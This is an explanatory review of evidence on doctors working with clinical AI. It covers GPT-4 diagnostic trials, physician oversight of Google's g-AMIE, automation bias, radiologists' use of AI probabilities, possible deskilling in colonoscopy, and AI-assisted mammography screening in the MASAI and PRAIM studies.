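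When doctors answered first and then read GPT-4's opinion, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12.

Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2024 result to the procedure rather than a better model, because GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials. That is plausible, but the doctors in the later trial also had more experience with LLMs. No group in that trial used the ordinary chatbot, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the procedure.

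The trial also provides little evidence about whether the doctors helped GPT-4. GPT-4 alone had the highest score, but its lead over the assisted doctors was not statistically significant, and the trial could have missed a real difference of a few points in either direction. For this comparison, the researchers used 30 of GPT-4's answers and counted the first three of the seven next steps it suggested, although nobody had told it to rank them. They describe the trial as exploratory.

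One of their later analyses suggests that a second opinion may add less than it appears to, because a doctor who shares her own diagnoses first may get them repeated back. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's own list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when it answered first and in 48% when it had already received the doctor's answers, even though its instructions were to disregard them.

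**Management decisions.** A management question often has several acceptable answers. One example from the 2025 trial is a 2 cm nodule found by chance in the upper part of a lung. The right choice may be an immediate biopsy for a patient who is unlikely to come back, or repeated scans for one with a short life expectancy. The researchers based five cases on real patients and released the information in stages, as a doctor would receive it.

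Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than doctors without it (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. Part of the gain came from writing longer answers, which earned more points, and adjusting for length reduced the advantage to 3.7 points. Wrong answers lost no points, so the researchers rated potential harm separately. They rated 4.2% of answers from doctors with GPT-4 as having a high likelihood of harm, compared with 2.9% from doctors without it. For a medium likelihood, the figures were 8.5% and 11.4%. GPT-4 therefore led doctors to include more of the right steps, but there is no good evidence that it made their plans safer.

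GPT-4 alone scored within a point of the doctors who used it. The confidence interval for that difference runs from about 7 points in the doctors' favour to 9 points in GPT-4's, so the doctors may have made its answers noticeably better or worse. GPT-4's lead over unaided doctors was not statistically significant either, so this trial is weak evidence about what happens when the AI is clearly better than the doctor.

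The three trials involved 212 doctors but only 11 different cases. More doctors make the averages more precise but don't show whether the results would hold for other diseases. GPT-4 is also an old model, and o1-preview scored higher on the same cases when Brodeur and colleagues tested it. Doctors could gain more from a model like o1-preview than from GPT-4, but they would find it harder to improve on.

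### Doctors who check an AI's consultation

The doctors in those trials worked through each case themselves. A busy clinic might prefer to have the AI interview the patient and a doctor check the result. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* tested this with g-AMIE, the Google system that interviews patients but is not allowed to give them a diagnosis or plan.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios and talked by text chat to g-AMIE, which then drafted a clinical note, with diagnoses and a plan, and a message to the patient. A primary care doctor with more than five years' experience read the transcript, edited the drafts, and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. For comparison, two groups did the same work as g-AMIE under the same rules: early-career primary care doctors, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who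 often work under a doctor's supervision. The supervising doctors did not know who had done each interview. Other doctors then rated both the original and the edited notes.

The supervisors' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios (7%) and reduced it in 13 (22%). The same supervisors improved the diagnoses of the early-career doctors in 20% of scenarios and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in about 17%. They evidently had less to add when the draft was already good. Before any edits, g-AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the early-career doctors and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to an AI grader that had the answers.

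Some of this may be regression towards the mean, as the paper acknowledges. A note that starts with a very high rating has more room to fall than to rise. Some edits may also have lowered the rating without making the diagnosis worse. Supervisors often shortened g-AMIE's long notes by cutting the reasons for its list of diagnoses. They did this partly for billing and for the next clinician to read the note, and the raters may not have considered either.

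Supervision was more useful for other parts of the work. g-AMIE's recommendations for follow-up tended to improve after the edits, although its choice of tests tended to get worse. The supervisors also corrected factual details. In one case, g-AMIE missed that the patient had pain in the upper right of the abdomen, so it ranked an inflamed gallbladder too low among the possible diagnoses. Such errors were about as common in notes written by people. But the independent raters judged that the supervisor had not edited the message to the patient appropriately in 43.3% of g-AMIE's cases.

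Supervising doctors took about 40% less time to review g-AMIE's work than different doctors in the earlier AMIE study took to hold full consultations by typing. This comparison doesn't measure how much time a clinic would save if its doctors normally talk to patients in person. Supervisors also spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's notes than on those from the human groups, and said in interviews that reviewing and editing took considerable effort.

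The supervisors had little chance to show what an experienced doctor can add. They had no training in the task and could not ask the patient questions before deciding. The scenarios were constructed cases with known answers, whereas many patients in real clinics never get a clear explanation for their complaints. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study. The researchers reasonably expect trained supervisors to do better, but nobody has yet shown that they would improve g-AMIE's diagnoses.

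### Pooled results

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from many fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper compared the pair with the human alone and with the "best of either", whichever of the human or the AI performed better on average in that experiment.

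The differences are measured as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. A value of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium.

| Experiments | Pair compared with the human alone | Pair compared with the best of either |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| AI better than the human | +0.74 | −0.54 |
| Human better than the AI | Smaller gain | +0.46 |

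The middle row applies to diagnostic AI that is more accurate than doctors. People did much better with the AI's help than without it, but clearly worse than the AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in case-by-case review. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

These averages include experiments outside medicine, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not calculate a separate result for medicine. Some experiments tested doctors, while others tested students or people doing paid tasks online. The experiments also varied enormously, so the averages are a poor prediction for any single hospital. The estimated gain over the human alone may be too high, because the researchers found signs that journals preferred to publish studies in which AI helped people. They found no such signs for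 the comparison with the better of the human or the AI alone.

Reviews restricted to health care report similar but less precise findings. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but together they outperformed either alone less often than expected. Teams also did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. That fits the poor results of the AMIE supervisors, who received a finished draft.

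Very few comparable studies of LLMs existed by mid-2025. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten medical studies that met their criteria, and could pool only two or three for any one outcome. Across two studies, clinicians were 1.59 times as likely to be right with an LLM as without one, but the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, so the estimate is practically useless. Combined scores for diagnosis and management, also from two studies, rose by about 5 points. That gain was statistically significant, but the predicted range for a new study runs from 32 points worse to 41 points better. In the studies that also tested an LLM alone, clinicians using one did not always outperform it.

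Nearly all of this research measures performance on a task. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that most of them reported benefits for teams of clinicians and AI. Researchers usually measured those benefits by short-term results, such as accuracy on a set of images, and seldom by what happened to patients.

Vaccaro and colleagues point out that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very harmful errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. A radiologist who wrongly overrides the head-scan software ten times and catches one bleed it missed makes the diagnoses less accurate overall. The patients may still be better off if the ten mistakes only led to unnecessary repeat scans. None of the three GPT-4 trials was large enough to measure such rare errors.

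### When the pair does better than both

Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that show when a human can improve on an AI. The experiments differed only in the task. Participants came from the same pool, used the same interface and got advice from an AI that was 73% accurate on each task.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
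| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People could hardly tell fake reviews from real ones, so they were poor at noticing when the AI was wrong. When identifying birds, they knew enough to reject many of its mistakes and accept its help with species they did not recognise. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that this difference explains their overall result. If they are right, doctors will find it harder to correct an AI as its lead in accuracy grows. Automation bias and algorithm aversion can make this worse by leading people to accept or reject advice for reasons that have little to do with its quality.

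Doctors can improve on a more accurate AI if they make different mistakes. A study in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* tested this using more than 40,000 diagnoses from doctors and five LLMs on over 2,100 written cases, according to ScienceBlog's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Medical Diagnoses*. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups of several doctors and several models gave the most reliable results. When the models failed, a doctor often had the right answer, and vice versa.

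This result does not contradict the GPT-4 trials, because the researchers combined diagnoses that the doctors and the models had made separately, so no doctor had to decide whether to trust the AI. In the example at the start of this section, a doctor has to find the 12 cases in which only she is right. A method that combines many opinions can use her answer without her having to judge the AI's. But it requires several doctors to diagnose every case, which few clinics could afford for ordinary patients.

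*Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* (Lam et al., 2025) examines the opposite arrangement, in which doctors advise the AI. It reports that physicians' input improved LLMs' diagnoses in complex cases, although the study had few cases and the clinicians had limited experience.

In the successful examples, the people knew something the AI did not, and the final answer used it. Tests on written cases give doctors little chance to add such knowledge, because they and the AI receive the same text. At the bedside, a doctor can examine the woman who fell and notice that she has become drowsy since the software read her scan. Doctors might therefore add more in practice than in these trials, but that is an inference, and it applies less to an AI that can read the whole record and question the patient itself.

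Hospitals could also give the doctor and the AI separate parts of the work, so that neither reviews the other's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments, out of more than 100, in which researchers had divided a task this way in advance. The pairs in those experiments did somewhat better than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Pairs also did relatively better when creating something, such as a text or an image, than when choosing between fixed options. The closest equivalent in medicine is writing notes and reports. Wang and colleagues found that LLMs improved the quality of clinicians' documentation, but factual errors remained in roughly 26% to 36% of it, so a clinician who signs such a note still has to check it against the record.

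## Why does a doctor's review sometimes lower accuracy?

A doctor who reviews an AI's answers can correct a wrong answer or replace a right one with a wrong one. If the AI is very accurate, most of its answers are right, so she has more chances to introduce an error than to fix one. This helps explain why doctors with AI rarely did better than a more accurate AI alone in the team trials.

### When review raises accuracy

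Let *p* be the probability that the AI is right. Let *o* be the share of its correct answers that the doctor wrongly overrides, and *c* the share of its wrong answers that she puts right. After her review, the share of correct answers is

*p*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

The first term covers the correct answers she leaves alone, and the second covers the mistakes she corrects. Without her, accuracy would be *p*, so review raises accuracy only if (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *po*, meaning that she corrects more mistakes than she introduces.

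A doctor who reviews two AI systems with equal care can improve the accuracy of the weaker one and reduce that of the stronger one. Suppose she wrongly overrides 5% of correct answers and corrects 30% of wrong ones. If the AI is right in 70 of 100 cases, she corrects 9 answers and wrongly overrides 3.5, which raises accuracy to 75.5%. If the AI is right in 90 cases, she corrects only 3 and wrongly overrides 4.5, which lowers accuracy to 88.5%.

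| AI alone | After this doctor's review | Highest *o* at which review still helps, if *c* is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75.5% | 12.9% |
| 80% | 82.0% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 3.3% |
| 95% | 91.8% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 94.4% | 0.3% |

She breaks even when the AI is right about 86% of the time.

The condition can also be written as *c*/*o* > *p*/(1 − *p*). If the AI is right 90% of the time, the doctor has to be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to override a right one for her review to raise accuracy. If it is right 99% of the time, she has to be more than 99 times as likely. The doctor in the table is six times as likely. She needs to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Telling her to be more sceptical won't necessarily help, because she would probably override more of both.

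The doctor in the previous section's example had the same *c*, but her *o* was 12.5%. With an AI that was right 80% of the time, she would have needed an *o* of 7.5% or lower to match the AI's accuracy.

The formula gives all mistakes equal weight. If correcting a wrong answer prevents *w* times as much harm as changing a right one causes, review is worthwhile when *w*(1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *po*. For the AI that is right 90% of the time, review lowers accuracy but can still be worth keeping if *w* is above 1.5.

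A doctor's *o* and *c* can change when the software does. A better version may no longer make the obvious mistakes. The remaining ones are probably harder to spot, which would lower *c*. Doctors may also trust the new version more, which would lower both rates. A hospital that measured these rates with last year's software can't assume they're still accurate.

### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

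Automation bias means accepting a system's output when the available evidence should have led the person to reject it. This lowers *c*. Algorithm aversion means discounting a system's advice even when the person knows the system is more accurate, which raises *o*. The same doctor can do both with different patients.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested how wrong advice affects clinicians. In the study, 259 doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners in nine US states each reviewed nine written cases from a pool of 45 real patients. The patients had acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortage of oxygen that can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or a combination. The clinicians judged how likely each condition was and decided whether to treat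 it. They did three cases alone and then six with an AI that scored each condition from 0 to 100.

The researchers looked separately at 28 of the AI's 135 predictions, and nearly all of those 28 were wrong. For these, clinicians diagnosed correctly 63% of the time on their own and 53% after seeing the AI's score. The share of correct treatment decisions fell from 62% to 50%, as clinicians gave more unnecessary treatments and missed more necessary ones. The researchers cite their own 2023 randomised survey as earlier evidence that wrong AI output can lead to wrong diagnoses.

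A doctor who accepts a wrong answer from the AI might have made the same mistake unaided, so the error isn't always due to automation bias. Clinicians got about 37% of these diagnoses wrong when working alone and about 47% wrong with the AI, so the advice can account for only about 10 percentage points.

The other 107 predictions were right 91% of the time on average. Clinicians chose the correct treatment 76% of the time alone and 81% of the time with these predictions, so those who saw them must have rejected roughly a tenth or more of the AI's correct answers. A doctor can have a sensible reason to disagree and still be wrong, so these rejections aren't necessarily algorithm aversion.

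Across all 135 predictions, the AI was right about 74% of the time, roughly as often as the clinicians working alone. The experiment therefore shows how clinicians respond to wrong advice, but not what happens when the AI is clearly more accurate than they are. The clinicians also always did the unaided cases first, so tiredness may explain part of the later decline in accuracy.

### What else changes the two rates

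If the doctor and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, *c* will be low however carefully she checks. A faint tumour that the software misses may be equally hard for a radiologist to see. In the extreme case, where the doctor would be wrong about every patient the AI gets wrong, she can't correct any of its errors, and any override either makes no difference or does harm.

Using AI can make doctors' answers more alike. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases both with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. Accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7% with the AI. Agreement between the pathologists, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, rose from 0.55 to 0.76, presumably largely because more of them reached the right answer. But when the AI is wrong,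 it can lead several pathologists to the same mistake, so a second opinion from a colleague who uses the same AI is less independent than it looks.

A doctor can raise *c* if she has information that the AI lacks, such as a change in the patient since the scan. The AI is especially likely to lack information when a doctor types a summary into an LLM. If she leaves out that the patient takes a blood thinner, the LLM may give an answer that fits her summary but is wrong for the patient. Its accuracy in tests on complete cases is then higher than *p*, and the doctor may be the only person able to notice the error.

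Time pressure probably lowers *c*, because checking the AI's answer takes longer than accepting it, and fear of lawsuits may give doctors another reason to defer to the AI. Clinicians in Jabbour's survey could pause and return later, which few can do on a ward. But they might take more care with a real patient.

### How radiologists use an AI's probabilities

Many imaging systems give a probability rather than a diagnosis, and the doctor has to combine it with her own estimate. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how 227 professional radiologists did this with chest X-rays from past patients at Stanford. The radiologists read some X-rays with the AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. The AI used only the X-ray. For the reference standard, five experienced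 chest radiologists assessed every patient, and the researchers counted a finding as present if the experts' average probability was above 50%.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its probabilities did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists did take the probabilities into account, and the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%. Their estimates became more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, but less accurate when it gave a probability in the middle of the range.

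The clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. Statistically combining each radiologist's estimate with the AI's gave an area under the curve of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. A perfect reviewer would therefore have improved on this AI, though only slightly.

Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes the radiologists made. They gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, an error the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, although both came from the same image, and so counted some of the evidence twice.

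Counting the same evidence twice can make a doctor less accurate than she would be without the AI. Giving the AI too little weight can waste good advice, but it can't make her worse, because she still moves in the right direction and only stops too early. Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts this patient's chance at 20%. The AI detects the same shadow and gives 40%, which is a sixfold increase in the odds compared with the usual 10%. If she treated the AI's figure as independent evidence and gave it full weight, she would go from 20% to 60%, which is higher than either estimate. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues found, she would go to about 32%. If the AI has only picked up the shadow she already considered, her estimate should stay close to 20%.

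The radiologists' behaviour fits this account. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although a correct combination of the evidence would have lowered them. The researchers also predicted how double-counting would affect each assessment and compared this with what happened to the radiologist's error, measured as the distance between her probability and the reference standard on a scale from 0 to 1:

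| Predicted effect of double-counting | Share of assessments | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, but not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Moves the right way, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The large improvement in a quarter of the assessments and the smaller losses in the rest almost exactly cancel out.

The algorithm dates from 2019, and the main results concern only two broad kinds of finding, so radiologists might gain more from current software. The reference standard was a panel's opinion rather than the patient's eventual diagnosis, but the results held under several other definitions of it. The participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who originally read these X-rays for Stanford, so a lack of effort or skill is unlikely to explain the results.

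### Do doctors lose skill when they work with AI?

A doctor who relies on an AI every day may become worse at the task it helps with. She would then probably find it harder to notice the AI's mistakes, and *c* would fall over time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, found direct evidence of this in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025).

Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look through the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the procedure. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced the software and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95%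 confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational and had no control group. The patients or the season may have differed between the two periods, and adjusting for factors such as age and sex can't rule that out. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

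Other doctors replied in the same journal. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias, a wrong judgement about one patient, from what they call skill reallocation. If software reliably finds polyps, doctors get less practice at finding them and may pay more attention to inspecting the whole bowel or deciding which growths matter. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software fails or misleads them. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov are more worried. They cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when they used AI, and they suspect that doctors wait for the software's markings instead of searching themselves.

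In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and the other critics, Budzyń and two co-authors described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for proper trials. They also pointed out that earlier trials would have exaggerated the benefit of AI if the doctors in their control groups had already lost skill through using AI elsewhere.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

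| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using the AI. After the researchers took the AI away, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. Six of the 13 doctors had got worse, five had got better and two had not changed.

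The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did their unaided colonoscopies, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, it would still matter in a hospital that uses AI on most days, because its doctors would not go without AI long enough to recover their skills.

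The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a moderate loss either. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate for adenomas was 0.69. The inexperienced doctors gained experience during the trial, which could hide a loss. In the last phase, two of them did fewer than 20 colonoscopies each and a third did only 25. The trial also ignored polyps under 5 mm. Neither study measured how well doctors catch growths that the software misses, and results from colonoscopy may not carry over to doctors who consult an LLM about written cases.

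### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Hospitals can ask doctors to record their own opinion before they see the AI's. This should limit automation bias, but experiments so far show little benefit. In a study by Everett and colleagues, doctors scored slightly higher when GPT-4 answered first. In one version of Agarwal's experiment, radiologists read fifty cases without AI and then reread them with it. The order of the readings had no detectable effect on diagnostic quality. Recording the doctor's opinion first may still be useful for audits, since it shows how often the doctor and the AI make different mistakes.

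Explanations made no significant difference either in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

The evidence on whether training helps is discouraging but incomplete. The radiologists in Agarwal's study read about the AI's accuracy, watched a video, studied fifty example X-rays with the AI's output and had to pass a comprehension test. Only 16% of them thought the AI was inaccurate, yet using it did not improve the group's accuracy on average. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. But the training taught them about the AI, not how to combine its probability estimate with their own, and the researchers calculate that radiologists who could do that would benefit greatly. They also cite later work in which radiologists with a better sense of their own accuracy gained more from AI, so training that tells doctors how often they are right might be worth testing.

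To preserve unaided skills, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of doctors' performance with and without it. Both precautions are sensible, but neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study tested them.

Another approach is to hide the AI's output when it is likely to mislead. In Jabbour's experiment, half the clinicians saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of its unreliable predictions:

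| Decisions where the AI was unreliable | Clinicians alone | AI's output shown | AI's output hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Correct treatment | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions restored diagnostic accuracy almost completely and returned unnecessary treatment to its usual level. But clinicians still missed needed treatments about as often as when they saw the wrong predictions. This is a serious drawback because, as Jabbour and colleagues note, leaving respiratory failure untreated may do more harm than treating it unnecessarily.

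The clinicians had confirmed that they understood the message to mean the AI might or might not suspect the condition. They may still have read it as a sign that the condition was absent, or they may have focused on the conditions for which they could see a score. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by 2 points among those who had. Experience with these tools may help, but the experienced group also included more doctors and older clinicians, and the researchers did not design the study to compare the two groups.

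The experiment also favored the method, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. Only about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. Real software would have to rely on its own uncertainty estimates instead, so it would hide more correct predictions and show some wrong ones that it had rated as near certain.

Agarwal and colleagues propose instead that the AI decide the cases in which it is confident, and that radiologists read most of the others without seeing its output. They calculate from their experiment that this could reduce harmful errors compared with having radiologists read every case, and save about half of the $10 that each reading costs. Even if a missed finding were extremely harmful, radiologists would need to read only about 51% of the cases.

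Nobody in the experiment worked this way. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining X-rays as they read any others, but Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may change their expectations when they know software has selected the cases. Jabbour's clinicians behaved differently when they knew the AI had withheld its prediction. A hospital would therefore have to test the division of work with its own radiologists before relying on the projected savings.

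## What has happened when AI took over part of the work with real patients?

Agarwal and colleagues calculated how work could be divided between AI and doctors, and breast screening programmes have tried a similar division with real patients. In a large Swedish trial, software decided whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. Screening found more cancers with the software, and radiologists did just over half as many readings as without it. There is much less evidence about software that reports on patients without a doctor, or about LLMs in live care. In the largest trial of an LLM in clinics, clinicians wrote better notes with the LLM, but the trial did not show that their patients did better.

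### One radiologist or two

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's national programme. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to this standard procedure or to screening with AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports how many cancers each procedure found.

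In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10:

- If the score was between 1 and 9, one radiologist read the scan.
- If the score was 10, two radiologists read it.
- If the scan was among the riskiest 1%, the software added a flag. The radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Only 7.2% of scans scored 10, so more than nine in ten each went to a single radiologist, who saw the score before reading the scan. On scans that scored 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologist was supposed to look at the image before turning the marks on.

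The researchers deliberately showed radiologists the score first, so that a low score would make them less inclined to recall healthy women and a high score would make them search harder. They were trying to use the same influence that causes automation bias when the software is wrong.

Radiologists still had the final say. They could recall a woman with a low score, dismiss a flag or take a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists. The same radiologists read scans from both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read.

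Gommers, Hernström and colleagues then followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds. The last three rows of the table come from this follow-up, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (2026).

| | Screening with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
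| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings by radiologists and almost no additional false alarms. For most women, the trial compared one radiologist using the AI software, Transpara, with two radiologists working without it, so it doesn't show that Transpara reads mammograms better than a radiologist does.

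Letting radiologists dismiss flags greatly reduced the number of recalls. They recalled only 38.9% of the women in the highest-risk group, even though their instructions favoured recall. If the programme had recalled every woman with a score of 10, it would have called back about 3,800 women instead of 1,110. Transpara's threshold was meant for sorting scans, not diagnosing cancer, so this isn't a fair test of the software alone. But the doctors did remove many false alarms, unlike in the experiments where doctors' review made a good AI's answers worse.

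### Did finding more cancers help the women?

Screening can find tumours that would never have made a woman ill, and treating those does only harm. Of the 76 additional cancers found in MASAI, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning those 23 had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Screening with AI found no more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the least likely to become dangerous, than screening without it. These are encouraging signs that the software helped to find tumours worth treating.

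The number of interval cancers is a better measure, because women usually discover these cancers through symptoms after screening has missed them. The researchers had decided in advance to consider screening with AI no worse than standard screening if they could rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Screening with AI therefore met this condition, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers. AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) nevertheless presents the 12% as a reduction.

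The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% was statistically significant, but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity here is the share of cancers found at screening out of a total that also includes interval cancers, which appear between screens. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (about 82 with AI and 93 without).

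Because the researchers assigned the women at random, both groups should have had about the same number of tumours. By the end of the follow-up, doctors had diagnosed about 65 more in the AI group, so the standard group presumably had about that many more undiagnosed tumours than the AI group. Some of these will turn up at the next screening, when they may be larger and harder to treat, while others may never cause illness. The sensitivity figure does not distinguish between the two, because every cancer found at screening counts as a success.

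Gommers and colleagues also report fewer interval cancers of the more worrying kinds. For example, 38 in the AI group were larger than 20 mm, compared with 48 in the standard group. They did not test whether chance could explain these differences. If earlier detection is helping, later screening rounds should find fewer advanced cancers in the AI group. MASAI has not reported deaths from breast cancer.

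Other programmes may get different results. MASAI used one make of mammography machine and one AI system, nearly all of its radiologists had more than five years' experience, and Sweden recalls few women by international standards. The gain in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the software and came to trust it more, so a new site might start with a smaller gain.

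### A study in which radiologists chose when to use AI

The German study PRAIM covered many more women than MASAI but was not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose, scan by scan, whether to use AI software called Vara MG. A woman counted as part of the AI group if at least one of her radiologists used it.

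The software tagged more than half of the scans as normal. It also had what its maker calls a safety net. If a radiologist was about to clear a scan that the software rated as highly suspicious, the software showed an alert marking the suspicious area, and she had to confirm or change her decision.

Letting radiologists choose makes the two groups hard to compare. They used the software more often for easy scans, so 59.4% of the scans in the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group. The researchers therefore weighted the results so that both groups had a similar mix of radiologists and of AI predictions. The weighting changed the results considerably:

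| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after weighting | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, as counted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after weighting | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Before the weighting, radiologists in the AI group found slightly more cancers and recalled many more women. After the weighting, they found 17.6% more cancers (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and recalled slightly fewer women.

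Weighting can only correct for differences that somebody recorded. Suppose a radiologist tended to open the AI viewer when a scan made her uneasy. The AI group would then contain more cancers for a reason unrelated to the software. Random assignment prevents this, which is why MASAI is stronger evidence even though it included less than a quarter as many women.

Eisemann and colleagues checked for such bias. The result did not change when they also adjusted for age, breast density and screening round. They then ran an analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, which should have shown no difference between the groups. They found a difference of 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so bias could still explain more than half of the gain. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

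The additional cancers also differed in kind from those in MASAI. After weighting, the AI group had 0.6 more in situ cancers and 0.4 more invasive cancers per 1,000 women, but only the in situ increase was statistically significant. This makes it more likely that some of the additional cancers would never have become dangerous.

PRAIM's most useful data are on disagreements between radiologists and the AI. The safety net showed 2,233 alerts in the AI group. Radiologists accepted 1,077, and 204 of those women had cancer. The second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. Radiologists also referred 8,032 scans for discussion although the AI had tagged them as normal. They recalled 1,905 of these women, of whom 20 had cancer.

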